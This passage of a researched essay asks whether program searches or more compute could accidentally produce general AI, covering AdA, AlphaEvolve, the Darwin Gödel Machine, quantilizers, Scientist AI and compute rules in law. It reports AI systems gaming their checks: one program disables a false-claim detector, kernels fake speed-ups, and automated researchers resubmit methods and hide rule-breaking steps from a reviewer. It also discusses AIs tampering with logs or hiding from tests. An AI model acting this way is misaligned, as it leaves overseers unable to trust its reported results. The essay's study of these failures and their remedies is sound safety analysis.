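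During training, AdA attempted each task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each. It earned reward only while it satisfied the goal. The world reset after every attempt but the network kept its memory, so experimenting in an early attempt could help it earn more reward in a later one. An automatic procedure picked tasks from a pool of 25 billion, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the network. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, including a week to train a smaller network that taught AdA at the start.

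The team then fixed AdA's settings and tested it on 30 new hand-designed tasks. AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did, although the humans complained of a lag in the controls. On one task it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Because its settings were fixed, all of this learning took place in its memory, using a learning method that the network had developed during training.

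More compute helped, but how much depended on the tasks. Larger networks adapted better, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. Increasing the pool of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also improved results, more so for a large network than a small one. When the tasks were too simple, making the network bigger helped less. A firm that gave such a system a thousand times the compute without new kinds of task would probably gain much less than it might expect from the extra compute.

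AdA was general only within its simulated world. In one hand-designed task, people could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations hardly ever came up in its training. AdA's memory was cleared before each new task, so it could not carry a plan from one task to another. It received its goal as a short list of numbers, but a network given its goal this way might still learn to pursue something else, as the network in CoinRun did when it ran past the coin. The results give no sign that AdA had a goal of its own, but the team measured how well it adapted, which would not necessarily reveal one.

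### A learning rule that worked on new games

AdA's learning method is hidden in the network that uses it. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes a search for a learning method that people can extract and reuse. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how experience changes a network. Experts normally write this rule as equations. Oh and colleagues replaced the equations with a second network, which began with random settings and so produced random updates.

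Hundreds of agents then played different games in parallel, all learning by the same rule. The researchers judged the rule by how well these agents played. They calculated how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' results, adjusted the rule in the direction that would have improved them, and repeated the process.

The search that produced the first version, Disco57, used 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that the search had not used. They then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, including Sokoban. They report that the rule beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It worked in games whose screens and controls were radically different from those in the search, and it could train much larger networks than the search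 had used. It also improved as the researchers used more games, more varied and complex games, and more experience overall.

The rule applies to far more games than any agent in the search could play, so in that sense the search did produce something broader than its parts. But the rule contains no knowledge of any particular game, so anyone who wants to use it on a new game has to train a new agent from scratch. The rule may matter to the claim about generality mainly indirectly, because a better learning rule makes it cheaper for other people to build a general AI on purpose. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had rarely compared the alternatives, so it is hard to tell which features of such searches matter most.

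### AlphaEvolve and the language model inside it

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to change programs, whereas AutoML-Zero changed them at random. It keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

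One of AlphaEvolve's first targets was matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines two grids of numbers. The school method for two 4 by 4 grids takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for complex numbers. If a computer splits larger grids into blocks and applies AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly, the number of steps for two *N* by *N* grids grows as about *N*^2.792, compared with *N*^2.807 for Strassen's. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 sizes tested and beat it for 14.

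Testing one candidate can take a lot of computing power. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better mathematical limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two *N*-by-*N* matrices must grow with *N*. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that looks for good solutions, and each version ran for about five hours on one graphics chip. In that time, a single core in the AutoML-Zero experiment could have tested at least 36 million programs. When each test takes this long, the candidates have to be well chosen. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* attributes AlphaEvolve's inventive changes to the code and mathematics its language model was trained on.

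This search produced an optimiser, since the winning program itself searches for something. But its objective was a formula in readable code, and it could only look for a smaller number. The researchers also checked the final answer separately in exact fractions, so that a rounding error would not be mistaken for a discovery.

People had to do much of the work of defining success. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead the search to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing AlphaEvolve's results.

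AlphaEvolve has also worked on the computing systems that AI depends on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, hardware circuit design, compiler-generated code, and kernels for matrix multiplication, which are small programs that do heavy arithmetic on a chip. Google uses such kernels to train its Gemini models, and AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its programs, so it has helped speed up the training of the kind of model it runs on.

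How quickly such a loop could accelerate depends on the size of each gain. If every round cut training time by 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. People would still have to choose each problem and put each result into use. Faster training does not change what the model learns unless its developers use the saved time to train it for longer.

Other people can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. AlphaEvolve has found learning methods as well as kernels and mathematical objects. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve produced new learning methods for games in which players cannot see everything, and that these beat the best existing methods.

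### When the search exploits its scorer

Mathematicians can check exactly whether a method of multiplying matrices is correct. Most scores used to judge programs are easier to game, and several searches for better programs have found ways to game them.

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of programs that use a language model to write software. At each step it picks some of them to modify their own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps the ones that still work. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the programs from falsely claiming to have used tools. One program scored well by disabling the scorer's detection of false claims instead of fixing the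 fault.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a similar problem in 2025 when it searched for faster CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Some of the apparent speed-ups came from flaws in the test, a weakness that *CUDA Agent* (2026) also mentions. Another search, in *CUDA-L1* (2025), found that a kernel could distort the timing by starting extra streams of work on the chip. The test showed the kernel running 18 times as fast, although the calculation took as long as before. The researchers warn that noticing such tricks often takes careful human inspection.

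If the score is simply the speed, a fake 18-fold speed-up easily beats a real improvement of 20 per cent. Two papers describe remedies that do not weaken the search. *CUDA Agent* gives each kernel one of only four scores, from −1 to 3, according to whether it is correct and how fast it is, so an impossible 18-fold gain can earn no more than the top score for a real one. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) instead tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states, so one that works in only a single case is less likely to pass.

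*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a search with many more safeguards. Agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways of training faults out of smaller language models. The search covered ten faults, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, read the score and tried again.

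Each method had to do well on three to five tests. On each test, the researchers measured what share *c* of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then combined the shares with a geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 60 per cent on an ordinary average. Here it scores zero, so exploiting one weak test doesn't help. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, and had another copy of Claude read the code before each trial. They hid one more test from the agents.

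For every fault, the leading method also improved the result on the secret test, so most of the progress was probably real. However, the researchers found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 5. Other agents built training data to imitate the tests. Some hid a rule-breaking step, such as using test data, so that the automatic reviewer would approve their method.

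This rate counts only the cheating that the researchers detected. As with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, running more agents makes it more likely that at least one will cheat, so larger searches need better checks.

The search could find the kernel with the false timing by trial and error, without understanding the test. But to conceal a step from a reviewer, an agent has to anticipate what the reviewer will look for. The agents could do this because they ran on a general language model. They cheated to improve the score they had been given as a target, which does not show that they had a lasting goal of their own.

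### Where the generality came from

None of these searches shows a specialised system becoming a general one by accident. AutoML-Zero produced a program that classifies images. AdA and the rule found by Oh and colleagues come closer, since both work on tasks outside their training. However, their designers intended this and achieved it by supplying billions of tasks or dozens of games, not by running a narrow search for longer.

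In AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's experiment, the most general part was the language model, which was there from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around its language model but did not change the model. These searches use the model's broad ability to make narrow products, such as a faster kernel or a training method for one fault. Nobody yet knows exactly how much of their success comes from the model. To find out, researchers would have to run the same search on the same problems with a strong model, a weak one and purely random changes. AutoML-Zero used random changes and far more candidates, but it worked on a different problem, so comparing it with these searches is only suggestive.

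Newer systems leave more of the search to the programs. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for managing the archive and choosing which agents to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and says that their improvements carried over between domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the results of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. These systems resemble the third route to an accidental general AI, in which a program manages its own search. However, they too start with a general language model, so they provide evidence about how general systems improve themselves but very little about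 whether a narrow system would become general.

A much larger search might still succeed where these did not. For example, a company could spend a billion dollars on a single search over network designs and produce a general AI, although no earlier system came close. One reason to doubt this is that such searches build on earlier candidates, so they can hardly ever find a design that stops working if any small detail changes, because no slightly worse design leads to it. If general AI does not depend on such a fragile design, cheaper searches should find partly general systems first, which would give people some warning.

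The warning could fail if all the improvements happened within one run. In a single experiment, AutoML-Zero went from an empty program to its best one through many intermediate discoveries. Luck also affected the results, since only 13 of 20 such experiments beat the hand-designed network. An unusually lucky search, or one over a slightly new kind of network, might pass through partly general systems that no earlier search had reached. The company would notice them only if it examined the candidates while the search was still running.

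## Limits built into the system: weaker search, smaller search spaces, less knowledge

Developers can try to design their search so that it never produces a partly general system, rather than rely on spotting one in time. They can weaken the search, restrict what it may return, or limit what the system knows and remembers. Some of these limits also reduce the damage from a faulty objective. Nearly all the limits make the system less useful, and developers are unlikely to accept one that reduces its usefulness too much.

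### Four conditions

Arbital's article on optimisation daemons lists four conditions and asks that at least one of them hold wherever a system applies optimisation pressure:

1. The pressure is too weak to create an optimiser, and the developers reliably know this.
2. The search space cannot contain an optimiser, however strong the pressure.
3. The AI doing the search understands the problem well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons.
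4. The AI creates only reasoning systems that share all its goals and safety properties.

Today a developer can check only the limit on the search space, and only when that space is simple. An engineer can list every part the amplifier program may use and show that fifty of them are too few to make a computer worth worrying about. Arbital's example is a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which would probably never produce an optimiser however much training it received. Data pass through such a network once, which leaves little room for trying a plan, judging it and trying another. A modern language model has many more layers and reads its own output as it writes, so it doesn't meet these limits.

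A smaller search space can exclude useful solutions. AutoML-Zero's programs could not contain loops, which ruled out a general AI but also made deeper networks harder to find. For the limit to hold, the list of parts available to the search must also be complete. Layzell's ten transistors became a radio because the search could also use the tracks on the circuit board.

Developers can measure how much compute a search uses, but nobody knows how much is too much. The Arbital article described the optimization pressure in all systems at the time as seemingly too weak, but acknowledged that nobody knew this reliably. Researchers have since found learned planning in a Sokoban network with only 1.29 million parameters.

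Tests on weak systems are also less reassuring than they seem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which selecting on a proxy can go wrong and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, starting with random error and ending with deliberate exploitation by an adversary. Exploitation comes last because a search has to be powerful to produce an adversary, and an adversary would have reason to wait until the tests were over.

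The last two conditions assume an AI advanced enough to recognise an optimiser. Giving it a list of forbidden designs may not be enough, because a search can return the nearest design that the list doesn't cover. If developers banned programs that search through a tree of moves, they might get a network that had learned to imitate such a program, as the chess network Leela did. Developers can make every program that an AI starts obey the same off switch, but they can't reliably check that all those programs have the same goals.

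### Budgets for compute and energy

The simplest way to weaken a search is to give each question a fixed amount of compute and stop when it runs out. A developer can set the limit in calculations or in energy. If a chip performs a trillion operations per joule, a limit of one kilowatt-hour allows 3.6 × 10^18 operations. An electricity meter outside the computer can enforce the energy limit even if the software miscounts its operations. But if the developer buys chips that are twice as efficient, the same energy limit allows twice as many operations. Better algorithms weaken both kinds of limit because they achieve more with each calculation.

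A budget per question also has to cover repeated questions. If each question allows 1,000 candidates, an engineer who asks a thousand times and keeps the best answer can search up to a million. The budget must also cover all the computation that follows from a request, because a program that can call itself or rent machines elsewhere can exceed the limit without the engineer's help. Even then, the budget applies only when the system is running, and training may already have put an optimiser inside the network.

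In AISI's hacking tests, the best models could manage only much shorter tasks when they had a twentieth of the tokens. That helps if the worry is hacking, but the same cut would presumably stop a model from finishing long pieces of legitimate programming. Extra tokens helped much less with medical questions, so a developer could avoid much of this loss of usefulness by setting separate token budgets for different tasks.

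### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how strongly a system selects instead of how much it computes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an AI that must make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable strategy causes a crash, a system that maximises profit will choose it. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, picks at random from, say, the most profitable 1 per cent of strategies.

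A quantilizer needs a base distribution *P*, which gives each action a probability and which people trust to be fairly safe. It also needs a utility *u*, which scores the actions, and a fraction *q*. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact formula. Let *M* be the lowest score for which the actions scoring above *M* have a total probability of at most *q* under *P*. The quantilizer then chooses action *x* with probability

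*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q* if *u*(*x*) > *M*

*Q*(*x*) = 0 if *u*(*x*) < *M*

Actions that score exactly *M* share the remaining probability in proportion to *P*.

No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely under *Q* as it was under *P*. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

E_*Q*[*c*] ≤ E_*P*[*c*] / *q*

where E is the average under each distribution. Nobody has to know what the cost is for this to hold. If designs drawn from *P* cause £2 of fire damage on average, designs chosen by a 1 per cent quantilizer cause at most £200 on average, even if the score ignores fire altogether.

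The next table uses the earlier example of the amplifier search, in which one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that always gets the highest score. Quality is again measured in standard deviations above a typical candidate, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.2 |
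| 0.01% | 100% | 0.0 |

A 1 per cent quantilizer does about as well as picking the best of 100 candidates, but its results do not get worse when the firm buys a faster computer, because it applies about 6.6 halvings of selection whether it looks at a thousand candidates or a billion. This addresses the claim about harm. The bound also covers the claim about generality, at least for searches that draw candidates from a known distribution. If one program in a billion contains a general AI, a 1 per cent quantilizer returns one at most once in ten million draws. The bound doesn't apply to ordinary network training, which adjusts one network step by step and does not draw from a trusted distribution.

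The rule that makes a quantilizer unlikely to choose an exploit also makes it unlikely to choose a brilliant answer. If a good engineer would design a revolutionary amplifier once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer will almost never choose that design. Lowering *q* makes the choice more likely but weakens the safety bound by the same factor. A LessWrong introduction, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes *q* as a setting that people can adjust to their tolerance for risk.

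The bound also covers only one choice. A firm that runs a 1 per cent quantilizer on the amplifier problem every night for 100 nights has a 63 per cent chance of choosing at least one exploit. Selecting in stages weakens the bound further. If one quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent and a second picks from the top 1 per cent of what the first would produce, the combined factor is 10,000 instead of 100. An exploit with a one-in-10,000 chance can then become a certainty. This is why Arbital's fourth condition requires that the systems an AI creates do not optimise too hard in combination with it.

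The safety of this approach depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares a good distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely to be safe, but does not explain where a trusted distribution would come from. Developers could record what people do and let the system imitate the best-scoring examples. This would provide a distribution for tasks that people already perform, such as laying out circuits, but not for tasks that nobody has done, because there would be no examples to record.

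In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind doubts that limiting the amount of optimisation is worthwhile. Such limits restrict planning everywhere, including where it is harmless, and the company expects them to reduce performance too much for the safety gained. That seems right for a company selling a general assistant. A firm designing amplifiers might give up the last few per cent of performance more readily, particularly if much of the apparent gain comes from errors in the score.

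### Short horizons and Christiano's warning

DeepMind is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. Suppose a program first writes tests for a piece of software, then writes the software, and gets a reward if the software passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests, because they make the later reward easier to get. In myopic (short-sighted) training, an overseer judges each step when it happens, and later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. The program then gains nothing by writing easy tests unless they fool the overseer. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues avoided this kind of reward hacking in language-model agents by combining myopic training with an overseer's approval. However, the system learns nothing from later results, so it can't discover a good strategy whose early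 steps look pointless to the overseer.

Paul Christiano thought that relying on narrow systems, and on the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it, could significantly postpone the point at which misaligned AI becomes fatal, though not indefinitely. By "narrow" he meant systems with limited, short-term goals, which might still be competent at many things.

Christiano's reason was that people will want better results than short-sighted oversight gives them. A manager could judge an AI's code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or by running it, watching how much memory it uses and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, so competition favours it. But training on these results also rewards code that hides complaints or alters the logs. If the manager discovers the tampering months later and trains against it, the AI may learn to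 stop tampering, or to tamper only where nobody will find out. An AI that has learned to avoid being found out months later has acquired a long-term goal, although the manager wanted only short pieces of work. Christiano loosely guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of this becoming a significant problem with roughly the techniques of the time.

One critic replied that the companies using the AI would suffer much of the harm from tampering, as they do when an employee falsifies the accounts, so they would have good reason to address it. This is persuasive for tampering that loses a company money, but less so for tampering that mainly hurts other people or when a quick fix would remove the visible symptoms. Christiano's argument also requires a system that can affect how people evaluate it, and a program that can only return an amplifier layout has no logs to alter.

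### A strong learner with little knowledge

Another way to keep a system narrow is to leave its search strong and limit its knowledge. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) assumed that AIs can already improve themselves, that nobody understands their internals, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway. He proposed having such an AI rewrite an AI as the shortest program that can still learn well, as confirmed by tests after a period of teaching. The shortest program leaves out anything that takes up a lot of space and can be learned later, such as a dictionary, history, most of biology and any detailed plan for acting on the world. A learner can start without such knowledge, just as an infant can learn any language without already knowing a word of it.

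People would then teach copies of this learner one subject each and record everything they gave each copy. One copy might become an extremely good theorem prover, and another might design hypersonic aircraft. Nobody can deduce the vocabulary of Chinese from first principles, so a specialist that never receives it won't know it. Each specialist would have fixed computing resources and restart from a saved copy after every task, so that it kept nothing from one task to the next. People could also compress it a second time after teaching, to remove its ability to learn.

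In this scheme, stronger optimisation produces a system that contains less, which is the opposite of the usual worry. However, the compressed program is a general learner, and it stays specialised only while people control its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues argued that pressure for compactness favours search procedures over memorised answers, so compression might remove a system's knowledge but make it better at planning.

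The scheme also relies on a self-improving AI that nobody understands to do the compressing. Drexler answered that people could return to a version saved before the AI became a problem. He added that they would not need to understand a suspicious structure to remove it, because a good compressor would replace it with something shorter that did the same job.

Drexler also acknowledged that it can be extremely hard to judge what a clever system could infer from informal knowledge about the world. He noted that the problems given to a system carry information too, since a request to design a heart valve reveals something about hearts. He added that people will want to combine specialised systems, because each solves only part of a problem, but a combination of safe systems may be dangerous.

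### Mathematics without the world

Mathematics is the most promising subject for this approach. People discussing it online have suggested training a proof system on no human data. It would start from axioms and rules of logic and set its own problems, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. However much compute it had, it would not learn from mathematics that people exist or what kind of computer it was running on.

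Others objected that people cannot keep computers secure even against human hackers, and that developers would have to log in to measure and repair the system. The system might break out of its software and infect a developer's machine without knowing anything about the developer. Layzell's radio and the CUDA kernel with the false timing support part of this objection, because both searches exploited the physical equipment that tested their candidates. A score from a clock on a real machine contains information about the hardware.

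The developers of a proof system could close that channel by scoring proofs only on whether a checker accepts them, and by counting steps instead of seconds. A large search might still find a flaw in the checker and use it to get a false proof accepted. But that falls far short of breaking out of a computer, and there is no obvious reason why a system with no knowledge of computers would go on to attempt a breakout.

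The main drawback is that such a system can only do mathematics. Anyone who wants its help with a bridge or a vaccine must first turn the problem into mathematics, which may reveal a lot about the world. Adding programming to the training data would make the system more useful, but the developers would have to remove revealing details such as the names that programmers give to variables. They would also have to do without language models trained on human writing, which give recent program searches such as AlphaEvolve a large head start.

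### Science that needs experiments

Restricting knowledge works much less well for a system that has to learn about the world. Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett of MIRI argued in 2024 that an AI able to do something like cure cancer would face obstacles that nobody could list beforehand, so it would have to find facts and develop skills that its training had not included. One of their examples is the work of Hodgkin and Huxley, who discovered how nerve cells carry electrical signals. Their experiments were possible because some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode, a fact that a developer would probably have left out when limiting a medical AI to relevant knowledge.

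People could approve each new thing the system learns, but this would slow the work down. Gillen and Barnett imagine an assistant that does four hours of research at a time and speeds up a field thirtyfold, which leaves its supervisor eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task. An assistant that restarts with an empty memory each time spends the whole session catching up, but one that keeps what it has learned can pursue plans that last much longer than four hours.

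This is a serious objection to Drexler's restarts, at least for laboratory work. Drexler suggested a looser version in which specialists keep compact results, such as theorems and circuit designs. That might be enough in mathematics, where a theorem can be used without the work that led to it. It is less clear that anyone could reduce months of work with cell cultures to such compact results.

Gillen and Barnett didn't claim that safe research systems were impossible in principle, and they accepted that an AI could be both safe and economically useful at easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple code. A reader suggested that research might be more like chess, because developers could select answers for their scientific merit without considering their effect on the world. The reply was that getting an AI to stay within such a limit is the hard part. A chess program stays within chess because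 its actions are chess moves, whereas a scientist has to order equipment, handle materials and persuade people to run trials.

### Narrow tasks with broad knowledge

In his 2019 model of many AI services, Drexler relied much less on keeping systems ignorant. He argued that a system can keep to a limited task while knowing a great deal about the world, and that some tasks, such as translation, benefit from this knowledge. Each service would have a limited job, and developers would also restrict the resources and information that reached it. He thought strong optimisation could help keep each service to its job, because optimising a system hard for one bounded task pushes it to lose whatever the task doesn't need.

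Drexler expected these limits to make systems only slightly less useful, since he thought broad abilities were best built by combining focused ones. Instead, the industry has mostly adapted general models to many jobs. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training general models on insecure code changed their behaviour on unrelated subjects, which also casts some doubt on the idea that a limited task can contain a system with broad knowledge.

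Drexler warned that the services in his model could help people build dangerous agents or addictive products. He also wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

### Scientist AI: safety that is meant to grow with compute

The limits described so far restrain extra compute or work around it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose a system that they claim would become safer and more accurate as its compute increased. They agree that both the probability and the severity of losing control of an AI agent grow with its compute, so their proposed system, called Scientist AI, isn't an agent.

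Scientist AI has a world model, which produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. For theories *T* that are ℓ(*T*) bits long, the calculation is in essence

*P*(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | data)

where *P*(*T* | data) is proportional to 2^(−ℓ(*T*)) × *P*(data | *T*). As in Solomonoff's rule, every theory that fits has some influence, but short ones count for most.

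Suppose two theories explain all the evidence about a drug equally well, but one is a bit shorter, in the literal sense of one binary digit. The shorter theory gets two-thirds of the weight and predicts no harm, while the other predicts a 90 per cent chance of harm. The weighted average is a 30 per cent chance of harm, so a safety check that rejects anything above 1 per cent would stop the trial. A network trained in the usual way might use only the shorter theory and classify the drug as safe.

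Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals, and it can act only by reporting probabilities. The case for adding compute is that each question has one correct probability given the data and the theories. Training rewards the network for approaching that probability, so a fully trained network could not give a different answer to serve some other purpose.

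The guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited compute, which real training never reaches, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't establish how large the errors are with any particular amount of compute. A network can also improve on average while remaining wrong about rare questions, just as a language model can have a low loss and still be bad at arithmetic. Questions about a new poison, for example, might be very rare in training and yet matter most.

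*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay arguing that safety methods in general should improve with compute, asks whether the proposed training method provably approaches the right probabilities and how good the approximation is along the way. Researchers have so far tried the method only on theories in particular domains, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AIs to handle. A reader of the essay found some encouragement in a more ordinary technique, pointing to Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, a small example of compute improving safety.

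The claim that every question has a single right answer also fails when the answer changes the outcome. If people trust a forecast that a bank will probably collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If they trust a forecast that the bank is sound, they leave their money there and it survives. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no influence. This restores a single answer, but it describes a slightly different world from the one in which people will act.

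Scientist AI also lacks a restricted search space. Its theories can be of any length, so some could contain agents, and the malign prior argument would apply to those. The network that approximates the calculation could contain a learned optimiser too. The paper proposes several safeguards against hidden agency, including training that does not depend on interaction with the real world. If they work, extra compute could reduce the chance of an accidental agent. Nobody has yet shown this in a system large enough to be dangerous.

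Extra compute would probably increase the harm from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. This turns the predictor into an agent, and a more accurate predictor would make a more capable agent. They propose security measures, laws, and another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers.

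Scientist AI would be less useful than an agent because people would have to choose and carry out actions themselves, which is slower. Bengio and colleagues hope to reduce this loss by letting ordinary agents work while Scientist AI estimates the risk of each action and blocks the dangerous ones. They require the checker to be at least as capable as the agent, so the company would have to build and run a second advanced AI. Their short-term version adapts an existing leading model as the checker, which is much cheaper but gives weaker assurances because it starts from a model with the training faults that Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

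## Compute limits in law and treaty proposals, and how they treat specialised systems

A company that limits its own AI gives up some performance, and its competitors may not do the same. Governments can impose the same limit on everybody. Since 2023 most such rules have relied on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. A rule based only on compute treats a chess program the same as a language model trained with as much compute. Several rules therefore add a test of generality, which largely determines whether they cover specialised systems.

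### Two tests in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't explain how to measure either quality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video.

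Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups. It included language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

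A model that meets this criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model trained with less compute can be general-purpose if it can do many tasks. The guidelines give several examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP. One that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose because it is too narrow. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather do not meet the criterion, and they are also too narrow.

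Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission planned to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

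These rules address the claim about generality only after a general system exists. If a chess network unexpectedly learned many other skills, the Act could cover it, because the definition depends on what a model can do. But the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and a search would first produce such a model at that stage. The guidelines do not address the claim about harm from specialised models. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which apply based on use rather than compute.

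Many specialised products are adapted general models. Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The experiments on emergent misalignment used far less than a third and still changed how models behaved on unrelated subjects.

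### California's law and a revoked federal order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes the law's main parts as transparency, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers, with civil penalties for companies that don't comply. The law does not limit how much compute a developer may use.

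SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A foundation model must have broad training data, be adaptable to a wide range of tasks and be "designed for generality of output", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If a firm used 10^27 operations to train a network on circuits and accidentally got a general system, it could argue that SB 53 didn't cover it, because the firm had used only narrow data and had never designed the network for generality. This would be harder to argue under the EU's definition, where a model's abilities count whatever its designers intended.

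The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold addressed the claim that more computing power makes a specialised AI more harmful, on the reasonable assumption that a narrow model could be dangerous in biology with a thousandth of the compute. However, it would not have covered MegaSyn, the program that proposed toxic molecules, because MegaSyn worked with small molecules rather than biological sequences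 and needed only an old desktop computer.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wants governments to permit AI tools but prevent more dangerous systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine three properties:

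- autonomy, which means carrying out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight;
- generality, which means a wide scope, including tasks the system was not trained for, and an ability to learn new ones;
- intelligence, which means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

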